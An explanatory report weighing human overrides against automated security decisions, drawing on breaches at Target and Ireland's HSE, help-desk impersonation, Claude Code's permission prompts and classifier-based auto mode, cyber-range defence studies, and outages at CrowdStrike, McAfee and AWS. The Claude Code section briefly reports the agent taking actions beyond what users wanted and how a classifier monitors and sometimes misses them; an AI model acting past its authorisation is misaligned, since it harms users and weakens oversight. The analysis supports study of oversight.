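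The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November with credentials they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had put malware on most of Target's tills that copied card numbers as customers paid. That day they also installed a second kind of malware on a server to move the numbers out of the company.

Target's detection system, from the security company FireEye, sent an urgent alert each time the thieves installed or updated the second kind of malware. Target's antivirus software had detected something suspicious on the same server around 28 November. The thieves began moving the stolen data out on 2 December and continued for two weeks. Target's executives testified that they didn't know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

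FireEye's system could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function often mistook harmless data for malware and could stop a company's email and web traffic. If they were right, turning it off may have been sensible at many companies. But with the function off, malware was deleted only if someone read the alert and acted on it, and nobody at Target did.

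Automatic deletion would probably have removed the second kind of malware on 30 November, before any card numbers left through that server. It might not have ended the theft, because the malware on the tills was already running and the thieves still had access to the network and could have tried another way to get the data out. They updated their malware twice in the first few days, so they would probably have noticed if it had disappeared. It is also unclear how they took the 70 million customer records, and therefore whether deletion would have protected them.

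Target's security team had two days between the first FireEye alert and the first loss of data, which was enough time for a person to act. Senate staff thought the team might have dismissed one alert, generically named "malware.binary", as a false positive if the system raised many alarms, but they didn't know whether it did. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators the company was asking whether "different judgments may have led to different outcomes".

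Cases like Target's give a one-sided view of turning off automatic deletion, because a breach can lead to a Senate inquiry, while a day without email caused by leaving the feature on does not. To judge whether Target's decision was reasonable when the team made it, you would have to weigh the breach against the mistaken deletions that turning the feature off prevented at Target and similar companies.

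### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 18 March 2021, someone at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March, the antivirus program on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, one of them for stealing passwords. But the program was set only to monitor, so it didn't block the commands, according to IT World Canada's *How falling for a phishing email led to a crippling ransomware attack*.

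Little seems to have happened for the next five weeks. BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm, suggests the first intruders may have sold their access to the Conti ransomware gang. On 7 May the attackers reached the HSE's servers, and over the next five days they got into seven hospitals.

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE commissioned, lists several more warnings. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, and another told the HSE about alerts on 12 May. On 13 May, the HSE's antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE didn't open an investigation after any of these warnings. The attackers started encrypting its files at 1 a.m. on 14 May.

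Staff then switched off every HSE computer system, including those that the ransomware hadn't touched. This cut off the attackers, but hospitals lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and five centres stopped radiotherapy. The attackers released a decryption key within a week without receiving a ransom, but the HSE didn't recover all its servers until 21 September. The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, excluding a lot of staff time, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

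If the antivirus program had been set to block, it would probably have stopped the commands it detected on 31 March. That might have made the computer less useful to the intruders, but they had already arranged a way back in and could have tried other tools. Blocking mode on the servers in May might have helped more, since PwC judged that the attackers used fairly well-known software and techniques. It is uncertain whether it would have recognised enough of what they did to prevent the encryption.

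Monitor mode can be reasonable. Microsoft starts its sign-in rules in a similar state so that customers can see what would break, and a hospital has good reason to worry about software that might block an X-ray system. If someone at the HSE chose monitor mode deliberately, they overrode every block the program would have made, but if it was a trial that nobody finished, it was closer to neglect. Either way, it was safe only if someone acted on what the program found. The HSE's antivirus monitoring service worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with staff on call at other times.

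Two other organisations limited the damage by responding to alerts. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin acted on an alert from its monitoring system and blocked the attackers' access before they could deploy the ransomware. On 13 May, the Department of Health's monitoring company told it that there were two pieces of malware on its network. The department called in outside help and installed a new security tool that day, and the tool prevented widespread encryption when the attackers tried to run the ransomware on 14 May. Even so, the department had to shut down some services, and its staff had no email until 20 May.

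Both organisations faced the same attack in the same week, which makes the comparison useful, but it isn't a controlled one because the HSE had over 70,000 devices in about 4,000 places and was much harder to defend. Still, it suggests that the HSE could have limited the damage by letting software block what it detected or by having people respond within about a day, and that it did neither. The department used both people and software, because its staff responded to the alert by installing software that could block automatically.

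### The help desk as a way in

Some attackers have targeted people who can override security decisions, which the attackers at Target and the HSE didn't need to do. If a sign-in system correctly refuses an impostor, who then persuades a help-desk worker to reset the password or remove the second proof of identity, the worker has made a harmful override.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered an attack of this kind in August 2023, according to a lawsuit it filed in 2025. It accused Cognizant, which ran its help desk, of giving passwords to a caller without checking who he was, and put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said Clorox had hired it for only a narrow range of services. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, was attacked in April 2025 and expected to lose about £300 million in profit as a result. Its chairman told a parliamentary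 committee that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, and journalists reported that they had deceived a help desk.

Help desks can't stop resetting passwords, because people forget them and lose their phones. Nearly every caller is genuine, so a worker who trusts everyone will almost always be right. But if each genuine reset prevents $100 of lost work, a single $380 million loss cancels the benefit of 3.8 million resets.

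The same arithmetic supports checking callers carefully. Suppose a company does 20,000 resets a year and an extra check costs $10 per reset, or $200,000 in total. If an impostor could cause a $380 million loss, the check pays for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that loss by just over 0.05 percentage points. For a small company that could lose only $1 million, the check would have to cut the chance by 20 points.

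This path appeals to attackers partly because better sign-in software doesn't close it. A stricter system may even lock out more genuine employees, and their additional calls would make an impostor's call harder to spot.

### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer for permission before running most commands or changing files. As with Defender's queued remedies, only a refusal counts as an override.

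Developers approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate may be reasonable, as with certificate warnings, because most commands are routine. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests.

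To test whether people check commands before approving them, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the commands instead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

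Software testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This is some of the clearest evidence that repeated requests reduce people's attention, although the testers were not security analysts.

Testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of them, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

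Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have felt, like some participants in the browser studies, that nothing bad could happen. A developer whose own files are at risk might be more careful. The 13.6% is better evidence of how bored people perform in an artificial setting than of how well an attentive engineer could do.

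The classifier's 89% may not carry over either. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It often identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks the agent to tidy up proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which she already knows. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

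Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work and an AI model graded the harm.

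Approval requests can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Edwards and his co-authors predicted that people would similarly turn off spam filters, though to avoid the filters' mistakes rather than to avoid questions. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less control than one that requires it for a few important actions.

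Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a piece of work. A plan is easier to judge than a long command, and the developer usually has an opinion about it. The rejections show that people will disagree with the software when they can judge what it proposes. Some of the rejections were probably about quality or taste rather than security, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

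Experienced users also approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex work, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises another Anthropic study. Monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed could be a better use of their attention than approving each step, provided they notice trouble before the agent does something they can't undo.

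Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans since 14 August 2026, and it creates a new kind of override. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job but may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. The user then gets a small number of requests that software has already found suspicious, which should be easier to take seriously than hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic doesn't report in either of its two accounts how often users overrule the classifier or how often they are right, so the 13.6% figure isn't enough to determine whether these overrides do more good than harm.

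## How do people, machines and mixed teams compare in tests of cyber defence?

Anthropic's testers judged one command at a time, but defending a network takes a long series of connected decisions. Shutting down a healthy machine and leaving an intruder alone both do harm. In the most realistic test of people and software at this job, five people did better overall than any of the automated defenders, mainly because they acted on fewer false alerts. But this test, like most of the others, compared people with machines. No published experiment seems to have randomly chosen which security staff could overrule automated defences.

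### Five people and four automated policies

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) set up 37 virtual machines on a cyber range, a closed network where people can practise attacks and defences safely. The machines belonged to a fictional organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files while a program called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time, roughly how long it needed to reach its goals if nobody stopped it.

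A defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers provided no command to reverse either action, so mistakes were expensive. An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the cost at each step was

cost = (confidentiality + integrity) of every compromised machine + availability of every machine switched off

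with half the availability rating for a machine that was only blocked. The payroll server, for example, scored 2, 5 and 5. An intruder on it cost the defender 7 points per step, switching it off cost 5, and blocking it cost 2.5. If switching it off would keep the intruder out completely, doing so was worthwhile only when the chance of a compromise was above 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. Blocking needed a chance of only 36%.

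The researchers tested four automated policies. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule of switching off or blocking whatever an alert pointed to. The other two were versions of Vejde, which used reinforcement learning: it tried actions in a simulator and adjusted its behaviour to reduce the penalties it received. One version trained on accurate alerts, and the other on alerts with false alarms and missed signals, each at a rate of 1%.

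Lore had two strategies. In "Guided" attacks it ignored machines that weren't on the fastest route to the payroll server. In "Exploratory" attacks it chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available. With the simulated employees at work, the average costs were as follows:

| Defender | Guided: intrusion | Guided: defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: intrusion | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total |
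|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Vejde | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against Exploratory attacks, people cut the cost by 74% compared with doing nothing. Vejde trained with errors came closest to them, but its cost was still three times theirs in those attacks and twice theirs in Guided ones. The researchers conclude that their learning agents were more efficient overall than the simple rule, but this is true only of the version trained with errors. The other version had a higher cost than the rule against both kinds of attack, with or without employees on the network.

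Doing nothing scored 73 points better than having a person defend against a Guided attack. That gap is tiny compared with the variation among the three people who faced the attack, so it doesn't show that they made things worse. Lore took over few valuable machines in these sessions, so any defender had little to save.

The result also depends on how the scoring weighs intrusions against lost availability. If intrusions had counted 10% more, the people would have scored about the same as doing nothing in Guided attacks. Intrusions would have had to count about 3.4 times as much for Vejde trained with errors to do the same. A bank that fears theft far more than losing email for an afternoon might therefore prefer an automated defender that scored badly in this test.

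The human sample was only five people, three facing Guided attacks and two facing Exploratory ones, while each automated policy had about 30 sessions. All five had experience analysing logs, but we can't infer from so few people how a typical security team would perform, especially when tired during a night shift.

### Why the people cost less

The software looked for new events every 30 seconds, so a two-hour session had 240 steps. In sessions with employees but no attacker, each type of attack signal had an average 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at each step, which amounts to about eight false signals of each type per session. Any policy that responds to every alert will therefore repeatedly switch off or block healthy machines.

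The simple rule had a similar result. In Guided attacks, its average cost rose from 4,721 without employees on the network to 9,525 with them, and nearly all the increase came from its own defensive actions. Training with errors made Vejde more cautious. It waited 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the version trained without errors and 88% for the rule.

People were even more cautious. In Guided attacks, they let Lore do more damage than any of the three active policies did, but their defence costs were 815 points, about a fifth of the best automated figure. In Exploratory attacks, they also had the lowest intrusion cost, though only by a few points. These results are a practical example of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described.

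However, the people and the software saw different information. The five people worked from the dashboard of Wazuh, the program that collected the network's logs. The automated defenders received a simplified record, which might show only a possible attempt to exploit a flaw on a certain file server. The researchers deliberately translated alerts into this record broadly to avoid missing attacks, so most alerts became possible attack steps, even when an employee's ordinary work had caused them.

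Some of the human advantage may therefore come from better evidence rather than better judgement. This distinction matters less when deciding whether to allow overrides than when comparing people with machines. A person who can read the original logs may correct software that can't, much as child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County corrected faulty scores by looking at the family's records. But this advantage could disappear if the next version of the software reads the logs too.

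The test also had technical faults. By mistake, the machine from which Lore started had no monitoring program, so no defender could see what happened there or remove the attacker completely. Some commands to switch off machines failed unnoticed. In some earlier rounds Lore wasn't working properly, and the researchers at first credited the automated defenders with its poor results. They discovered the problem only when they compared the defenders with the policy of doing nothing. A buyer watching a vendor's demonstration might ask for the same comparison.

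### The employees who switched machines back on

The closest thing to an override in the study by Nyberg and colleagues happened by accident. The simulated employees could at first turn machines on, as real employees can, and they turned machines back on after the automated defender had switched them off. The researchers called these employees one of the biggest threats to the network's security, compared them to people with poor security training, and removed their ability to turn machines on.

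The employees were scripts, so these weren't overrides, but the episode shows how easily ordinary work can undo containment. An employee who finds a computer off in the morning will probably turn it on without asking why it was off.

It is unclear whether the restarts did more harm than good. With employees on the network, the automated defenders lost far more points to their own actions than to Lore, so some of the restarted machines were probably healthy. But the scoring couldn't have credited a useful restart, because it deducted points from the moment the defender sent the command to switch a machine off, whether or not the machine was still off later.

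### Guessing where the attacker will strike

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, gave people and software a much simpler task. Six points on a diagram stood for stores of data in a cloud system. In each of 40 rounds the defender chose one to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded unless both had chosen the same one. The score for the round was

score = value of the data protected ÷ value of all the data

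The attacker was a program that learned from its results. It chose at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds, but 8% of the time in the last ten.

Eighty online workers with jobs in software or IT services played as defenders against the attacker. All of them saw the payoffs and the results of each round, and half also saw forecasts calculated from a model of how the attacker might move. Two automated defenders played the same role, one learning only from results and the other also using the model.

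The ranking changed during the game. Both groups of people scored higher on average than both automated defenders in the first ten rounds, the automated defenders led in the next ten, and people led again in the last 20. At the end, the people with forecasts ranked first and the automated defender without the model ranked last. The differences were small, and the ranges of scores overlapped at every stage.

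This result doesn't establish that people are better than the programs. The study compared 40 people in each group with 40 simulated runs of each program, but did not test the gap between humans and machines statistically. The two human groups weren't randomly assigned either, because workers chose which version of the game to accept.

The scoring also made it hard for anyone to do much better than others. If the attacker and the defender both chose at random, the attacker would succeed in five rounds out of six, and each success would take a sixth of the value on average, so the defender would score 1 − 5/36, or 86.1%. People with forecasts averaged 85.9% and people without them 85.3%, both slightly below the score for random play. They may still have played with some skill, because the attacker became less random as the game went on.

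The difference of 0.6 percentage points between the human groups could easily be chance (p = 0.33). With 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so the forecasts might have helped slightly. People who saw the forecasts finished in a median of 255 seconds, compared with 342 for those who didn't, a difference of about six seconds per round. They may have used the forecasts to think more efficiently, or just followed them.

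Unlike the automated defenders, people tended to repeat a choice that had just worked and avoid one that had just failed. After a successful defence, they chose the same point again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so only 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. Someone choosing at random would return to the same point 17% of the time. An attacker who noticed this habit could strike the point the defender had just abandoned, so a human operator isn't necessarily less predictable than software.

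The experiment involved no overrides. The forecasts never included a recommendation about which point to defend, so participants had no machine decision to accept or reject.

### Learning from scripted attackers

Prebot, Du and Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University used a game closer to network defence in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (2023). They recruited 120 people online to protect seven machines. At each step, the player could monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove an intruder or restore a machine. Players lost points whenever the attacker held administrator rights on a machine.

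The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of two attackers. "Beeline" had information about the network and went straight for its most important server, while "Meander" tried to take over every machine in one area before moving to the next. Each player played seven games of 25 steps against their assigned attacker.

On average, players lost 56 points per game to Beeline, the fast attacker, and 35 to Meander, the slow one. A player who did nothing would have lost 160 points to Beeline and 100 to Meander, so the two groups did equally well in proportion to the maximum loss, each losing about 35% of it.

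Players improved more against Beeline than against Meander. Beeline caused more trouble in the early games, but the players facing it learned to anticipate its route and acted earlier. Those facing Meander improved little, perhaps because a wandering attacker has less of a pattern to learn.

The game had no time limit and the attacker waited for the player's next click, so the results don't show that human defenders can keep up with fast attacks. "Fast" meant that the attacker needed fewer steps to reach its target. Beeline also followed a script, so it couldn't change its route when players learned to block it. Only 12 of the 120 players had both more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field.

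*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared these players with simulated defenders that imitate how people learn from experience. Each simulated defender stores the situations it meets, what it did and what happened. In a new situation, it retrieves similar ones and chooses the action that had the best results in them, giving more weight to memories that are easier to retrieve.

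The researchers ran 40 of these simulated defenders through 2,000 games under each condition. Like the people, the programs did worse against Beeline at first and then improved, though people learned more efficiently. But similar learning curves don't show that people and programs made the same decisions, and Du and colleagues left predicting individual players' choices for later work.

A defender that imitates people could be a useful opponent in training, or a teammate whose behaviour a person can predict. Having a person check its decisions might be less useful, because the person and the defender would probably share blind spots.

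### Teams of people and software

The Carnegie Mellon group then tested people working with such agents, in a 2025 experiment that Aref and colleagues cite. Each person defended a network alongside one of three software partners. Teams did best with the partner that learned from remembered experience, less well with one that followed fixed rules, and worst with one that acted at random. The first two partners reduced people's effort, but the researchers worried that people might rely on them too much.

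In these teams, the person and the software each took their own actions. This division of labour also did relatively well in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. We can't tell from these tests what would have happened if the person had been able to cancel the software's actions.

Military researchers tested a prototype defence agent with professionals at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022 (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). They gave the agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. Each team had to keep a simulated power grid running, and an outage of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the agent, the teams defended their own systems while attacking each other's.

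Random assignment is a strength, but six teams are too few to prove much. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the agent had no effect, the three teams that had it would take the top three places one time in 20. The teams' results also affected each other, since a team that defended itself quickly had more time to attack its rivals. The researchers measured how long the systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments. They reported that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators needed further work.

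The NATO trial randomised access to the agent, so it could show at most whether access helps. Testing whether human overrides help would require giving all six teams the same agent and allowing only half of them to override it.

SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a larger comparison by Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions. Its three-day contest had 36 challenges, and 120 teams entered with AI agents and 958 without. The best AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges, and the best human-only teams solved 16%. Weaker teams sometimes solved more with AI, but the lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it. They often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box attributed to poor oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools.

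Experts may plausibly get more from an AI agent because they notice sooner when it is making no progress, but the contest can't confirm this. SecurityBrief doesn't report any random assignment, and teams that bring AI agents are likely to differ from those that don't. Hack The Box also sells training, so it has an interest in finding that AI works best for trained users.

Stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop is a kind of intervention, but it mostly saves time. Nobody in the contest recorded how often teams rejected an agent's suggestion or whether they were right to do so.

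### Finding and fixing flaws

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems found software flaws, attacked each other and patched their own programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last against some of the world's best human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

Machines have improved a great deal since then. At the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. People built these systems but couldn't step in during the final. No human teams tackled the same task, so the results show what software can do alone, but they don't show whether a human reviewer would have improved its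 patches.

In 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines, the agents patched flaws more often than they broke in. But a patch can close a flaw and also break the service, for example by stopping an online shop from taking orders. Once a patch also had to keep the service running, the defenders no longer had a significant advantage.

Automated tests catch some of these problems, but only those their writers thought to test for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had already passed a benchmark's tests. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. These were ordinary bug fixes, mostly from older models, so the rejection rate for security patches written today may be quite different.

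A maintainer who rejects a patch that software has proposed and tested is making a human-in-the-loop override. The rejection rate measures how often this happens, but not whether the decisions were good. Maintainers reject patches that break other code, but also patches whose style they dislike. If an untidy patch closes a flaw that attackers are already using, holding it back for a week could do more harm than merging it.

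To find out whether reviewers' rejections help, researchers would have to follow the rejected patches as well as the accepted ones. Suppose software writes 100 patches that pass their tests and reviewers reject 50. If 40 of the rejected patches would have broken something, the reviewers were very useful. If only five would have, the reviewers delayed 45 good fixes to stop five bad ones. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasted and how badly the five would have failed.

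### What a trial of overrides would need

A cyber range like Nyberg's would suit a randomised trial of overrides, because it keeps a full log of what the attacker did. Every session would use the same automated defender and have a person watching. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, the person could restart a machine, reopen its connections or block something the software had not blocked, while in the rest they could only watch. Comparing the average losses in the two groups would show whether being able to override helped.

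Researchers could also check each override in the log against Lore's record to see which were useful. They could then estimate *h*, the share of wrong decisions that people reverse, and *f*, the share of right decisions that they reverse, instead of using figures for bail judges or merchants.

The number of sessions needed depends on how much results vary. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

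sessions in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In Guided attacks with employees present, the cost of Vejde trained with errors had a standard deviation of 694 points. If overrides reduced the average cost by 500 points, detecting the difference would take about 31 sessions in each group, or roughly 124 hours of attacks, which seems feasible. In Exploratory attacks, the standard deviation was 4,745 points, and detecting even a 1,000-point reduction would take about 360 sessions in each group. Human intervention could increase or decrease the variation, so a small pilot would have to come first.

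Rare mistakes would remain hard to measure. If the software correctly contained three machines per session and people wrongly released 3% of them, 31 sessions would produce about three harmful releases. That is too few to reliably estimate the average damage from such a release, and whether overrides are worth allowing may depend on that average.

The trial would also need an attacker who targets the operators, because Lore attacks only machines. In half of the sessions, for example, a caller could pose convincingly as a doctor who has lost access to her patients' records. Researchers could then measure how much these calls raise *f*.

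## Where has human oversight clearly helped?

Until someone runs a trial like that, the best evidence that people can improve on automated decisions comes from individual incidents. Judging the person's contribution to an incident requires knowing what the automation did, what information or abilities the person had that it lacked, how much time there was, and what would probably have happened without the person's intervention.

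It also matters whether the person prevented the harm or repaired it afterwards. An engineer who restores 500 crashed computers is indispensable, but her work doesn't show that someone watching the software would have prevented the crash.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and regularly receives new rules for recognising attacks. The company released some of these rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows computers then crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

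CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type was defined with 21 values to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. For months this made no difference, because every rule accepted anything as the 21st value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific 21st value. Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

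Several checks could have caught the mismatch between the 21 values the rule required and the smaller number Falcon supplied. CrowdStrike didn't compare the two numbers when it built Falcon, and Falcon didn't check that a value existed before reading it. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything as the 21st value. CrowdStrike wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values when it wrote the program that checks new rules before release, so the program passed the faulty rule. CrowdStrike also released the rules without a staged rollout.

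A person asked to approve the update would probably have missed the fault too, because the rule looked reasonable and the mistake was in code that CrowdStrike had released five months earlier. An engineer who compared the rule with that code would have seen the mistake, but someone approving a routine update that has passed its tests has little reason to compare them.

A staged rollout would very probably have exposed the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had started with one computer in 1,000 and waited an hour, about 8,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million. But it would have needed to stage every set of rules. Staging the February version would not have exposed the fault, which was harmless until a rule used the 21st value.

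When a rule is released in stages, customers who are still waiting for it can't detect the attack it describes. But CrowdStrike meant the July rules to gather data on possible new techniques, and that work could surely have waited an hour.

CrowdStrike now releases rules to larger and larger groups of computers and withdraws them if problems appear. It also lets customers choose where and when to receive them. A customer able to delay the July rules by a day would probably have avoided the crashes, as long as CrowdStrike withdrew them in the meantime.

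In July 2024, people helped mainly by repairing computers that a faulty CrowdStrike update had taken offline. Removing the faulty rules from each affected computer was a useful override, but it came after the damage. CrowdStrike said about 99% of Windows computers running its Falcon software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

### McAfee's missing test

McAfee, another security company, had caused a similar failure 14 years earlier. It released a file of virus descriptions at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. Its antivirus program then mistook a valid Windows system file for a virus on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a warning from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT. Some computers lost their network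 connection or kept restarting, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

McAfee said the file had passed its quality tests. The blog 404 Tech Support (2010), describing a briefing by McAfee's chief executive, reported that an engineer with about 15 years at the company had changed the test environment to match a defence customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. As a result, the tests missed the conflict with Windows XP. This account is second-hand, but IEEE Spectrum also reported that McAfee blamed a change in its test environment.

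If the account is right, automated testing would have caught the fault had a person not interfered with the tests. A staged rollout would probably have caught it too, without depending on the laboratory being set up correctly.

The update was hard to undo because it had cut computers off from the network. Companies that used McAfee's central management tool seem to have spread the faulty file faster, but they couldn't use the tool to reverse it on computers that had lost their connection, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. This is a problem for the argument that software can safely act first because staff can reverse its mistakes, since the reversal has to work on a machine that the mistake has already broken.

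eWeek reported that companies avoided the problem if they had left one optional scanning feature off, which was the default. Administrators who turned it on presumably wanted more protection, but the extra scanning made their computers less reliable that day.

### Amazon's automation could not repair itself

Amazon's outage of October 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of automation that couldn't recover without people, although the software involved keeps services running rather than stopping attackers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date, because the computers behind each name change constantly.

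AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this software failed. One program draws up lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program put the latest list into the directory. Before starting, each copy checks once that its list is newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly, and before it finished, another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it replaced the new list with its old one. The other copy then deleted that old list, leaving no addresses for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

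The deletion also prevented any copy from installing another list. The directory entry became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Without the engineers, the entry would presumably have stayed empty, so this is strong evidence that AWS needed people who could repair its automation. But customers had already lost service, and some of the effects lasted until the following afternoon.

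One of those effects was in the software that manages AWS's physical servers. It had so much work queued that jobs expired before it could finish them, and it then queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the software, and by 5:28 a.m. it was managing all the servers again. AWS could now automate those steps, but that night its engineers had to work them out first.

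The engineers overruled a working automatic system later that morning. AWS uses load balancers to share traffic among servers, and software removes any server that fails a health check. New servers were going into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so healthy servers sometimes failed the check. The software kept removing servers and putting them back. This overloaded the checking system, which then began to take whole groups of servers out of service.

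AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal so that all the healthy machines could return to service. They had been working on the delayed network settings for hours, so they presumably knew that a failed check no longer meant a broken machine. AWS credits this override with ending the connection errors, although it also says customers had them until 2:09 p.m.

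The override may have prevented only about an hour of errors, because network settings were arriving normally again by 10:36 a.m., though the overloaded checks might have prolonged the problem without it. The engineers turned automatic removal back on at 2:09 p.m. During the four and a half hours it was off, a load balancer that had really failed might have stayed in service. AWS doesn't report that this happened, and switching off automatic removal temporarily seems reasonable when the checks themselves are unreliable.

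### A login that took half a second longer

The discovery of the xz backdoor in March 2024 is a better example of prevention. Xz is a free compression package used in many Linux systems. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that someone hid malicious code in two versions, released in late February and on 9 March. The code interfered with SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, and could probably have let an attacker in.

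Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. In one measurement, a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He at first suspected only the version packaged by Debian, a Linux distributor, but he investigated and on 29 March announced a backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He wrote that he was not a security researcher.

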